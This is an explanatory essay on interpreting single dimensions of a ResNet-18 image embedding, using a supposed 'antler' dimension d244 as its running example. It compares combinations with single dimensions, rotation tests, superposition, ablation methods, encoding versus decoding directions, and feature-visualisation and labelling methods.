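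Drawing the map partly makes up for this. When only two dimensions have weight, the map is a scatter plot of the two, possibly rotated, and a user can see a slanted boundary on it. With more dimensions, the map roughly shows the directions in which the images vary most, even if those directions don't line up with individual dimensions. A concept spread over several dimensions can therefore appear when the user raises all their weights together, but may be hard to recognise when the user raises them one at a time.

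Suppose that on each of nine dimensions, deer with antlers average 1 standard deviation higher than deer without, and that within each group the dimensions vary independently. Each dimension alone then has an AUC of 0.76. Adding the nine values puts the group averages 9 apart, but the standard deviation of the sum is only √9 = 3, because the independent variations partly cancel. The sum therefore separates the groups by 3 standard deviations and has an AUC of 0.98.

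Dividing the deer halfway between the two averages misclassifies about 31 of 100 deer on a single dimension and about 7 on the sum of all nine. A user who tried the nine sliders one at a time would see nine maps that separate the deer poorly, and might conclude that the network doesn't clearly represent antlers. This may have happened with DeepVA's SIFT features, which helped to group the deer only in combination.

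The map with equal weights wouldn't help this user either. After standardising, the direction shared by the nine dimensions has a variance of 2.6, which is too small to show beside a direction with a variance of several dozen. If only these nine dimensions were weighted, the shared direction would become the main axis of the map, since the other eight directions among them have variances of 0.8 each.

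The gain from adding dimensions depends on how independent they are. If every pair of the nine had a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the sum would separate the deer by only 1.6 standard deviations, with an AUC of 0.87.

If d244 were added to the original example and separated the deer by 2 standard deviations, its AUC would be 0.92. Its map would look convincing, and it would be the best single dimension by a wide margin, but the other nine combined would separate the deer better. So testing one dimension can't show that the concept is absent from the embedding or that no other dimension encodes it.

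### Whether the axes are special

Early evidence suggested that single units are not special. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked at the images with the highest values along random directions. According to Fong and Vedaldi's *Net2Vec* (2018), these images seemed to share a theme, just as the top images for single units do. DeepVA's row of the nine deer with the highest d244 values is the same kind of evidence. If random directions also produce rows with an obvious theme, such a row can't show that d244 is special.

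Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the inspection of top images with a score over a whole collection. They gathered photographs in which most concepts, from colours to objects and their parts, had labels for every pixel. There were 1,197 concepts in all. To score a channel against a concept, they did the following:

1. Find the level that only 0.5% of the channel's responses exceed, counting every position in every image.
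2. Enlarge the channel's grid of responses to the size of the labelled image, and mark the area above that level.
3. Compute the IoU of the marked and labelled areas, which is their overlap divided by their combined area.

Bau and colleagues called a channel a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. The threshold has to be fairly low because the marked area is so small. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels, a channel that marks 0.5% of them can score at most 0.1, even if every pixel it marks shows the concept. But the threshold is also lenient, because if the concept fills only 0.5% of the pixels, the same channel scores 0.04 when only about 8% of the area it marks shows the concept. They say that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more.

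"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) tested whether individual channels match human concepts better than other directions do. It applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained in this case to recognise kinds of places. The rotation gives 256 new directions at right angles to one another and keeps all the information. If concepts were equally easy to find in any direction, the rotated layer should have had detectors for about as many different concepts as the original. It had detectors for 80% fewer, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

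A longer account by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeats the rotation ten times on networks trained to recognise places and objects, and finds a drop in both. It also suggests that the 2013 comparison missed the difference because a random direction looks better when judged by its top images than when scored over the whole collection. One rotated direction seemed to detect heads well in its top images, but its score over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single channel.

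It is less certain how far this carries over to ResNet-18. Zhou and colleagues found noticeably fewer detectors when they trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's responses during training and is used throughout ResNet-18. But ResNet-152, a much deeper relative that also uses batch normalisation, had detectors for more concepts than any other design they compared. A ResNet-18 that they trained to caption photographs also had many object detectors in its last convolutional layer.

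### Where the special axes come from

Rotating a layer can leave a network's accuracy almost unchanged. Zhou and colleagues rotated the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and retrained the layers after it. The network then classified 51.7% of places correctly, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without the rotation.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, got the opposite result. They also rotated a layer, froze it and retrained the rest, but retraining didn't reverse the large drop in accuracy. When they did this to one layer after another, the error rose about as much as if they had never trained those layers.

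Zhou's team rotated the responses after ReLU, where the next layer can undo the rotation by recombining the directions. Brown's team rotated them before ReLU, which changes which values ReLU sets to zero, and later layers can't recover what it removes. This supports the usual explanation that the axes are special because ReLU acts on each of them separately.

ResNet-18's embedding consists of 512 averages, and the single linear layer after it could exactly undo any rotation of them. So if dimension d244 is special, that is because of the ReLU applied before the averaging.

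### Do different networks find the same axes?

If training reliably leads to the same axes, two networks that start from different random weights should end up with similar dimensions, though possibly in a different order. Two studies from 2023 seem to disagree about whether they do.

In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) paired the dimensions of two networks to maximize the average correlation between partners, allowing a dimension to have several partners if the networks had different numbers of dimensions. When they gradually rotated one network's axes, the correlation fell steadily, whereas it would have stayed the same on average if the axes were arbitrary. This happened in early and late layers, and for pairs of networks that differed in starting point, design, or training dataset.

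Brown and colleagues also matched the dimensions of separately trained networks one to one and found that the match was far from perfect. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed it. Two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones, except when the networks were the narrowest tested.

Both results can be true because they use different baselines. Khosla and Williams compared trained axes with randomly rotated ones, whereas Brown's team compared them with a perfect match and with untrained networks. The axes of separately trained networks agree more than arbitrary axes would, but much less than they would if every network found the same set. A useful check would be whether a second ResNet-18, trained from another starting point, also has a dimension that separates deer by antlers. If it doesn't, the link to d244 is an accident of one training run, although it may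 still be real in that network.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved that under certain conditions the axes of two networks have to match. They begin with two networks whose responses are the same up to a linear map, so that one can compute each network's dimensions as weighted combinations of the other's. Suppose this holds both before a ReLU and at the next layer. ReLU puts a bend in the next layer's responses wherever a dimension crosses zero. A linear map can't remove a bend, so the bends of the two networks have to be in the same places, and each bend belongs to one axis. The share of axes that match is at least

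m / d

where d is the number of axes in the layer and m is the smallest number of them that any network of that design could use and still do the task as well. If a task required at least 400 of 512 axes, at least 78% of them would have to match.

A second theorem requires the networks to agree only at their final layer, and derives agreement at the earlier layers by working backwards one layer at a time. To prove this, Yamins and Nayebi assume that the networks are minimal, roughly meaning that no unit is redundant, and that their weights don't fall in a rare set of exceptions. They acknowledge that nobody has established either assumption for trained networks. Minimality seems especially doubtful in the very wide networks that Brown's team used, so the weak matches there don't contradict the theorem.

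Yamins and Nayebi state the main theorems for plain layers and expect the ideas to carry over to convolutional networks. They also show that the axes are not privileged in the running sum that a transformer passes from layer to layer. ResNet-18 also adds up the outputs of its blocks, but it applies ReLU to each sum, so this exception may not apply.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorems show that the axes of one network match those of another, not that they match human concepts. Two networks could share an axis that responds to a mixture that has no name. Khosla and Williams note that most units don't seem to have a meaning people can recognise, although networks still depend on them. The case that axes are special is fairly strong, but it leaves open whether any single axis encodes antlers.

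### One channel against many

Two findings give good reason to expect some concepts to fall on an axis. In the rotation experiment, far more concepts matched single channels than random directions, and human raters judged 194 of the 256 channels in that layer of AlexNet interpretable. But random directions are a weak baseline, so the nine-dimension example needs a comparison with the best direction rather than a typical one.

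Fong and Vedaldi made that comparison using the same labelled photographs and an AlexNet trained to classify objects. For each concept, they learned from one set of images how to combine all the channels in a layer, then tested the combination against a single channel on other images. The first task was to say whether the concept appeared anywhere in the picture, and the second was to mark the pixels that showed it. For the first task, they averaged each channel over all positions, which gives the same kind of number as d244 appears to be.

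In the last convolutional layer, the combination of channels did at least as well as the single channel for 88.1% of concepts when detecting whether the concept was present, and for 75.7% when marking its pixels. Combinations helped even with simple concepts, scoring up to four times as high as a single channel for some colours.

The remaining concepts provide little support for the idea of one concept per axis. Fong and Vedaldi looked at 133 concepts for which the combination was worse than the single channel at detecting whether the concept was present. Of these, 103 had at most 20 training examples, and only one had 100 or more. With so few examples, a combination of 256 channels can fit chance features of the training images. The single channel may have done better on these concepts because the combination was badly estimated.

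The comparison is slightly unfair to single channels. For the task of detecting whether the concept was present, Fong and Vedaldi used the channel with the largest coefficient in the learned combination, which need not be the channel that does best by itself. For example, if two channels carry nearly the same information, the combination may split the weight between them, leaving a less useful third channel with the largest coefficient.

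The same study also measured how many channels a concept needs. When detecting whether a concept was present, performance for most kinds of concept stopped improving at about 50 of the 256 channels, while scenes needed only about 15. When marking the pixels that showed the concept, the best number was 8 for object parts and materials, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Antlers are an object part, so if ResNet-18 is similar, several to several dozen dimensions probably contribute to detecting them.

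A single channel can still be a useful clue, because a channel that marks a concept well by itself usually matters in the combination too. For 82% of the concepts in the last convolutional layer, how well each channel did alone correlated significantly with the size of its coefficient in the combination. This makes it reasonable to search for d244 with sliders, as long as the user treats the result as one contributor to the concept and not as the whole concept.

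The single channels also failed in a way that can't be seen from their top images. In many pictures of dogs and trains, the best channel did not overlap the object at all, often because none of its responses reached the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi therefore recommend showing examples from every tenth of the range of scores instead of only the highest. For d244, this means looking at antlered deer with middling or low values.

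### More concepts than dimensions

Fong and Vedaldi give a reason to doubt that each dimension has one meaning. A network that processes complicated photographs probably has to represent many more concepts than it has channels. ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions to distinguish 1,000 categories, which have parts, textures and typical backgrounds. If the network represents more than 512 concepts, it can't reserve a separate dimension for each one.

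Superposition is a way to fit more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose that four dimensions have to carry six concepts, and each concept raises a different pair of them by 1:

| Concept | First dimension | Second dimension | Third dimension | Fourth dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antlers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle wheels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
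| Table lamps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Snow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Windows | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If only one concept is present, the sum of the first two dimensions is 2 for antlers and at most 1 for anything else. The sum identifies antlers perfectly, but the first dimension alone is just as high for wheels and lamps as for antlers. On a map of deer, which contains no wheels or lamps, the first dimension would appear to encode only antlers.

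The arrangement fails when too many concepts appear together. A picture with wheels and fur gives the values 1, 1, 1, 1, and so does a picture with antlers and windows. Superposition therefore works best when most concepts are absent from most images.

In this example, every dimension is polysemantic, because three unrelated concepts raise each one. Polysemanticity is a property of one dimension, whereas superposition describes how a whole layer stores its concepts. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition of a polysemantic unit, in which two distinct concepts must each make the unit respond strongly, and changing those responses must affect what the network does with both concepts. They write that researchers have increasingly moved from single units to directions and other structures in the whole layer because polysemantic units turned out to be common.

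A polysemantic channel can be hard to distinguish from one with a single broad meaning. One AlexNet channel that Fong and Vedaldi examined responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which could be mistaken for three separate concepts. If d244 were high for antlers, goat horns and coral, it might encode something like "branching or pointed shapes", in which case the label "antler" would be wrong but the dimension would still have one meaning.

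Counting the labels matched to a channel doesn't show how many concepts it encodes. Fong and Vedaldi found that many channels were the best match for several concepts, but this was inevitable with 1,189 concepts and only 256 channels, which average 4.6 concepts per channel whatever the channels respond to. Network Dissection has the opposite bias. It keeps only the best label for each channel, so it doesn't show whether the channel also responds to other concepts.

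### Splitting a dimension into its meanings

One remedy is to describe a channel with a logical formula such as "(cat or car) and white". This extends Network Dissection and still scores a description by the overlap between the marked area and the area that fits the description. There are too many formulas to try them all, so researchers usually keep only a few promising ones at each step. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula. When the concepts overlapped, between 10% and 40% of the formulas from the usual search were not the best.

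If "antlers or bicycle wheels" fitted d244 much better than "antlers", that would be good evidence that d244 does not encode antlers exclusively. But the best formula of up to three concepts can never score lower than the best single concept, because the search includes single concepts. A small improvement may therefore not be evidence of a second concept unless it also appears on held-out images.

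Other methods split a channel by grouping the images that activate it. Some judge the result by whether each group fits a human description, as Kopf and colleagues did in 2025. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, object that people and networks may divide things differently. A description such as "dark" could cover black and brown objects even if the network treats the two colours as entirely different.

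They instead looked at how the network produced each high value. For every image that activated a feature (their name for a dimension just before the final layer), they recorded how much of each earlier channel was active. They reduced this record to one number per image and counted the clusters these numbers formed, using a criterion that penalises extra clusters. If birds and cars activate a feature through different earlier channels, they form separate clusters.

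Norrenbrock and colleagues tested the method on a mixture of bird and car photographs. Many features were used for both bird and car categories, and the method separated the birds from the cars perfectly in three network designs, without using information about which was which. With a network based on ResNet-50, it found an average of 2.6 concepts per feature on birds alone and 4.9 on ImageNet.

Splitting the features also improved the network's predictions. On ImageNet, the lists of categories needed to include the right one 88% of the time became about a third shorter after the split, because a feature activated by one concept no longer raised the scores of categories associated only with its other concepts. This suggests that the clusters correspond to real differences and are not just a product of the clustering.

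These averages are not estimates for ResNet-18, whose final layer can combine all 512 dimensions freely for each category. The networks in this study allow each category to use at most five features, and each feature counts either fully or not at all. On ImageNet, each feature has to serve about 100 categories on average, so it is unlikely to have a single meaning. The design also rules out superposition in these features, so the results show that a dimension can be polysemantic without it. In ResNet-18, superposition is possible too.

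### The comparison to add

The reweighting test would say much more about whether d244 carries antlers alone if it came with a comparison between the best single dimension and the best combination. One needs no map for this, only the embeddings and the labels:

1. Divide the images into a training set and a held-out set.
2. On the training set, find the single dimension with the highest AUC.
3. On the same set, fit a weighted combination of all 512 dimensions that predicts whether antlers are present. This is known as a linear probe.
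4. Fit another combination without the dimension chosen in the second step.
5. Compute the AUC of all three on the held-out set.

The held-out set is essential because, with 50 training images and 512 dimensions, a combination can almost always separate the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Penalising large coefficients reduces this problem, and one can choose the penalty's size by splitting the training set again. One also needs more photographs than DeepVA used, since Fong and Vedaldi's combinations mostly failed for concepts with fewer than 100 examples, and the whole antler task had 50.

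The table gives some invented results and what they would suggest.

| Best single dimension | Best combination | Combination without that dimension | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.70 | One dimension carries nearly all the information about antlers |
| 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | One dimension is enough, but others carry the same information |
| 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.98 | The concept is spread over several dimensions |
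| 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | No useful direction found with these images |

With 50 held-out images of each kind, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a combination of dimensions that scores 0.94 is not clearly better than a single dimension that scores 0.92. Because both scores use the same images, it helps to resample those images many times and compute the difference between the scores each time.

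Random rotations would show whether the axes matter for this concept in particular. Each of a hundred trials rotates the standardised embeddings at random, finds the best of the 512 new dimensions on the training set, and scores it on the held-out set. The rotation leaves the best combination unchanged, since every direction in the original embedding still exists in the rotated one. If d244 scored 0.92 and the best rotated dimensions usually scored about 0.65, antlers would lie unusually close to one of the network's own axes. If the best rotated dimensions often scored above 0.9 as well, finding antlers on d244 would not be special.

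## Whether the network uses the dimension

Setting the 1,000 weights that connect d244 to ResNet-18's category scores to zero would stop the network from using d244. But this wouldn't change the embeddings, so every map of the deer would stay the same, including the one on which they line up by antler. A map made from embeddings therefore can't show whether the network uses d244.

To find out what the network does with d244, one has to examine the final layer, or change d244 inside the network and see how the output changes. Moving a slider doesn't show this, because it leaves the network unchanged.

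### Present but unused

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found clear cases of information that a network holds but doesn't use. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on an empty background. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch, plus one extra list from which it computes its answer.

Researchers tested whether a patch's list contained the count by training a linear probe to predict the count from it. They tested whether the network used the list by replacing it with the corresponding list from another picture and checking whether the answer changed. In the final layers, the probe was right more than 90% of the time for patches that contained a shape, but replacing their lists had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet copying the list for one shape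 from a picture of two shapes into a picture of one changed the answer from 1 to 2. This pattern held in 20 pairs of pictures. The task is artificial, but the results show that a good probe score is neither necessary nor sufficient for the network to use a list.

ResNet-18's embedding is unlikely to contain anything so completely unused, because the network's final layer takes all 512 dimensions as input. The transformer can leave a patch unused at the end because its answer comes from the extra list. For d244, the relevant measure is how much it adds to each score.

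### Reading the final layer

The final layer computes the score of category c as

score_c = b_c + Σₖ V_ck xₖ

where xₖ is the image's value on dimension k, V_ck is the network weight from that dimension to the category, and b_c is a constant. Dimension k adds exactly V_ck xₖ, and this is its whole effect on the score. The formula needs the raw values, not the standardised ones behind the map. It also assumes that d244 is the average of a single channel, as seems likely.

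The network converts the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. If d244 added 0.5 to all 1,000 scores, it would change nothing. It matters only if it adds more to some categories than to others, as in this invented example of a photograph in which d244 is 2:

| Category | Score from everything else | Network weight from d244 | Added by d244 | Total score |
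|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibex | 7.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 8.6 |
| Impala | 8.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8.3 |
| Park bench | 1.2 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 1.1 |

The network answers "ibex", but would answer "impala" if d244 were zero.

### A network with no category for deer

ImageNet's 1,000 categories don't include deer, elk, moose or reindeer. The closest are three antelopes, the hartebeest, impala and gazelle. The other horned animals include ibex, bighorn, ram, ox, bison and water buffalo. All of these animals have horns rather than antlers.

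ResNet-18 therefore can't use d10 to recognise deer, because "deer" is not one of its output classes. It might use d10 as evidence for antelopes or against birds. "Deer" may still describe which of the 100 photographs have high values on d10, but "antelope-like animal" could be closer to what training produced. Bian and colleagues suggest that the network learned concepts such as "deer" and "antlers" from ImageNet's labels, but it can't have learned these two directly from them.

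A network can nevertheless learn to detect objects that are not among its training categories. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One channel had learned to detect airplanes, which were not a category. A threshold on its response distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, counting both groups equally. Detecting airplanes is useful for recognising airfields and hangars, which were categories. It is harder to see how a deer detector would help with ImageNet, apart from recognising animals that resemble deer.

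For d10, one would compare the network weights for the three antelopes with those for the many kinds of bird. For d244, one would compare the weights for horned animals with those for hoofed animals without horns, such as the llama, the Arabian camel and the sorrel horse. Sorting all 1,000 network weights is also useful, because looking only at the expected categories would miss a large weight for an unexpected one, such as mountain bikes.

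A large network weight on d244 shows that the network uses d244, but not that it uses d244 to detect antlers. Edited photographs can show how much of the network's response to antlers passes through d244. Suppose removing a stag's antlers lowers the hartebeest score by 2.0 and d244 by 0.5, and the network's weight from d244 to that score is 0.4. Then d244 accounts for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the fall, or a tenth, and the other 511 dimensions account for the rest.

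### Three ways to remove a dimension

In earlier layers, a channel affects the output through many later operations, and no single table of network weights gives its effect. Researchers then use ablation, which replaces the channel's value and measures the change in the output. The result depends on the replacement. Take a photograph with a d244 of 1.0, in a collection where the average is 0.9, and a category with a network weight of 0.4:

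- Zero ablation sets d244 to 0 and lowers the score by 0.40.
- Mean ablation sets it to 0.9 and lowers the score by 0.04.
- Resampling takes the value from another image. If that value is 0.3, the score falls by 0.28.

Zero ablation makes d244 look important here, but the category receives most of the 0.40 from nearly every image. Mean ablation removes only this image's difference from the average. Resampling always uses a value that really occurs, but it requires averaging over many replacements.

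Mean ablation isn't always gentler than zero ablation. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed more and more channels from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that setting them to their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because ReLU makes zero a common value, so it disrupts later layers less than a constant weak response does.

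### When another dimension fills in

Redundancy can hide a dimension's role. If "ibex" leads "impala" by 0.5, and d244 and another dimension each contribute 0.4 to that lead, removing either one leaves "ibex" ahead by 0.1, while removing both puts it behind by 0.3. Someone who ablated them one at a time and looked only at the network's answer would conclude that neither mattered.

In the final layer, one can avoid this mistake by looking at the scores instead of the answers. It is harder to avoid in earlier layers. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that ablating one unit for a grammatical distinction in a language model hardly changed the predictions, because many other units carried the same distinction. It recommends ablating the whole direction, which removes the information from all of those units at once. For antlers, this would mean removing a combination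 of dimensions from the embedding, not only d244.

### Do selective channels matter?

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether the channels that respond mainly to one category are the ones a network needs most. They scored each channel's selectivity as

(m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is its average response to its favourite category and m₂ its average response to all the others. They then set one channel at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images.

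In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective single units may be misleading, though they measured selectivity for categories, not for concepts such as antlers.

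Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected to averaging the damage over all categories. When they removed a channel for beds from an AlexNet trained on places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Losses in individual categories barely change an average over all 365. Removing a more selective channel tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-hit category.

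Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the last block of a ResNet-18, whose averaged outputs form the embedding. Removing a single channel generally did more damage to the category it affected most than removing a random direction did. This is some of the best evidence that individual dimensions of ResNet-18 have specialised roles, though it concerns image categories rather than a concept such as antlers.

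In Bau's 2020 study, the researchers removed several channels of VGG-16 together and tested how well the network could still tell one kind of place from all the others, a task where guessing would be right half the time. For each kind of place, they ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on training images, then tested the removals on other images.

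| Channels removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four most important channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 barely affected accuracy over all 365 categories, which fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. Bau and colleagues concluded that the detectors are not spurious and that each matters to a specific set of categories. Their conclusion is consistent with the measurements by Morcos's team, who also found small overall effects from single channels. The two teams disagreed about what those measurements imply for the study of single units, and the results for individual categories support Bau's team.

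However, Bau's team chose the four channels because removing them did damage, and then looked up what they detected. The antler test starts with a dimension that seems to detect something, and would still have to show that removing it does damage. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) follows this second order with an audio model. It first identified 26 neurons that responded specifically to classical music and jazz, then set them to zero, which affected classification more than removing random neurons did. But the effect of removing 26 neurons together is much easier to detect than the effect of removing one dimension.

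### What later work added

Ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether it had to learn to work that way. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises the results as showing that networks didn't need selective units and that selectivity sometimes made them worse. A network could presumably classify antelopes well without any dimension like d244, but that is little evidence about whether this ResNet-18 uses d244.

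*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each channel of ResNet-50 adds to the score of the top category. For earlier layers, the estimates add up to the score, much as the terms V_ck xₖ do in the final layer. Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than responses were, so many channels that respond to an image contribute little to the score, and a strong response can even lower it.

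They then grouped channels that tend to contribute together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from these groups, greatly reduced accuracy on the category "black widow" but left other categories largely unaffected. Choosing channels by their responses instead meant removing more of them before the network lost a category. This is a direct reason for caution about d244, because Bian and colleagues found it through its values alone.

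### Reading a concept and writing it

Even with the right concept, the direction that best detects it can be the wrong one for testing its use. Consider two dimensions, p and q. Antlers add 1 to p, while trees add 1 to both:

| Picture shows | p | q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antlers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trees | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The encoding direction is the change that antlers make to the embedding, here 1 for p and 0 for q. The decoding direction is the combination that recovers whether antlers are present, here p − q. Antlers don't affect q, but subtracting it removes the effect of trees from p.

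If a category has network weights of 0.3 for p and 0.5 for q, adding antlers to a picture raises the category's score by 0.3. But moving the embedding along the decoding direction would add 1 to p and subtract 1 from q, which lowers the score by 0.2. Someone who ran this test would wrongly conclude that antlers count against the category.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) showed that this distinction matters in real networks. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin, and measured the true encoding direction by comparing each picture with and without the concept. In every convolutional layer of VGG-16, a linear classifier separated the two groups of pictures better than the difference between their averages did, but that difference was closer to the true direction. The classifier separated the groups better partly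 because it cancelled out unrelated features.

The difference between averages would still be wrong if trees were more common in the pictures with antlers, so the comparison needs pictures with both antlers and trees, with only antlers, with only trees, and with neither.

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) developed a method that learns the encoding and decoding directions together without labelled concepts. They used the decoding direction to find where a concept appears in an image, and moved the embedding along the encoding direction to see how the output changed.

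In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, about 82% of the image patches that a learned direction picked out showed the concept it was named after, compared with 69% for single channels. But the network's output was less sensitive to the learned directions, which had an average score of 0.61 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 for single channels. In VGG-16, the output was more sensitive to the learned directions than to single channels.

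### If the aim is only to sort images

A defender of the reweighting test could reply that most of this is irrelevant to DeepVA's purpose. Someone sorting photographs of deer needs the embedding to contain information about antlers, whether or not ResNet-18 would have used it. Bian and colleagues removed the final layer because they wanted the embedding for a task the network had not been trained for. In their system, the map replaces the final layer, and the user decides how much d244 counts.

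The reply is right about sorting. A dimension with tiny network weights for every category could still sort the deer perfectly, so small weights are not a good reason to reject it. The user only needs to know whether the dimension sorts new photographs correctly.

But Bian and colleagues also write that the match between concepts and dimensions "illustrates the internal learning process" of the network. A sorted map is not enough to support that claim about the network. Explaining why ResNet-18 classifies a particular stag as an ibex, or correcting the mistake, requires the network weights from d244 to those categories and a test of what happens when d244 changes.

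## How other ways of interpreting a dimension compare

The quickest way to find out what d244 stands for without a map is to sort the images by their d244 value and look at them in order. Other methods generate an image that maximizes d244, search for words that fit it, or start from the concept and look for the direction that tracks it best. These methods differ in what a person has to supply and in whether the result can support a claim about separation, detection, sole carriage or use.

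### Sorting the images

When all the weight is on d244, the map is a line of images sorted by d244, so a sorted list gives the same evidence about that dimension. Bian and colleagues based their strongest conclusion, that large values imply antlers, on the two ends of such a list rather than on the map.

A list can also include far more images than a map. Mapping 50,000 photographs would require about 1.25 billion distances, and most of the pictures would be hidden behind others, whereas a computer can sort 50,000 numbers in a fraction of a second. The list can therefore include the cars, chandeliers and bare trees that a map of deer leaves out, and such images are necessary to support a claim about what the dimension detects.

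Looking only at the top-ranked images can still mislead. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) describes a unit that responds to spiderwebs but gets the label "spider" because the two often appear together. It recommends adding contrastive examples. For d244, a good example would closely resemble the top-ranked deer images but have a low value, such as a picture of a stag in the same woods after it has shed its antlers.

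*ChannelExplorer*, by Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, helps users find candidate dimensions before sorting by one. The user puts images into groups, and a heatmap shows how strongly each channel responds to each image, so channels that respond to only one group stand out. This is faster than trying sliders one by one, but among 512 channels some will match a small group by chance.

### Synthesising an image

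Activation maximisation, or feature visualisation, creates a new picture instead of choosing among existing ones. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes it, one starts with some picture x and repeats this step:

x ← x + η · ∂d244/∂x

The last term, the gradient, is how fast d244 would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter, and η sets the step size. Each step changes only the picture, not the network.

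Optimising an image to raise a dimension's value tends to produce fine-grained noise unless constraints are added. To reduce this noise, *SALVE* (2025) penalises large pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also randomly transforms the image at every step, so that a pattern has to raise the dimension's value under many small changes.

For d244, the result might be a picture of many antlers. They would probably fill the frame, because d244 appears to be an average over 49 positions and is highest when all of them respond. The picture might instead show forked lines with no animal attached, which would be evidence against the label "antler" that a collection of deer images could not provide.

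However, the method shows only what gives a dimension its highest values. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) mentions the criticism that it can miss features that produce, say, 70% of the maximum. If antlers gave d244 its highest values and bicycle wheels gave 70% of that, the picture would show antlers but no wheels.

The same paper tested how much these pictures help people. Participants saw either synthetic or real images with extreme values for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs also had a high value. They did well above chance with synthetic images and even better with real ones. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) asked people which of two square patches would change a unit's response more when it covered part of a photograph. Synthetic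 images did not help them more than simple alternatives.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) suggests a reason. In one network, Inception-V1, synthetic images made for the last layer were processed by very different units in earlier layers than natural images were. A picture that maximises d244 may therefore show little about how d244 responds to photographs. Real images seem better for a first look at d244, with a synthetic image used afterwards to check for patterns missing from the collection.

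*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) puts the cost of one test with human judges at $12,000 and uses a model in place of the judges. This makes it practical to test directions that combine several dimensions as well as single dimensions, and so to check whether d244's top images are easier to interpret than those of a random direction.

### Finding words automatically

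Network Dissection could only label channels with concepts that people had marked in photographs. CLIP-Dissect, from 2023, doesn't need marked photographs because it uses CLIP to compare pictures with words. It gives each dimension the best match from a large vocabulary, so it can't return a concept such as "antler" if the vocabulary doesn't include it.

LINE, the labelling method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, can go beyond its starting vocabulary. For d244, it would work like this:

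1. Put ten ImageNet categories on a scoreboard, the five with the highest average d244 and five random ones. The top five might include the ibex and the hartebeest.
2. Have a language model read the scoreboard and suggest a new label, perhaps "horns" or "antlers".
3. Generate five pictures of the suggestion, run them through ResNet-18, and add the label to the scoreboard with its average d244.
4. Repeat the second and third steps ten times, then have the language model suggest one broader label that covers the best three.

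The method needs the values of d244 but no access to the network's weights. On average, the language model generated the winning label for a quarter of the dimensions Zaigrajew and colleagues tested. Two unrelated labels with high scores on the scoreboard suggest that the dimension is polysemantic. But the search can find one meaning and miss the others, or fail when the starting categories are unrelated to the right answer.

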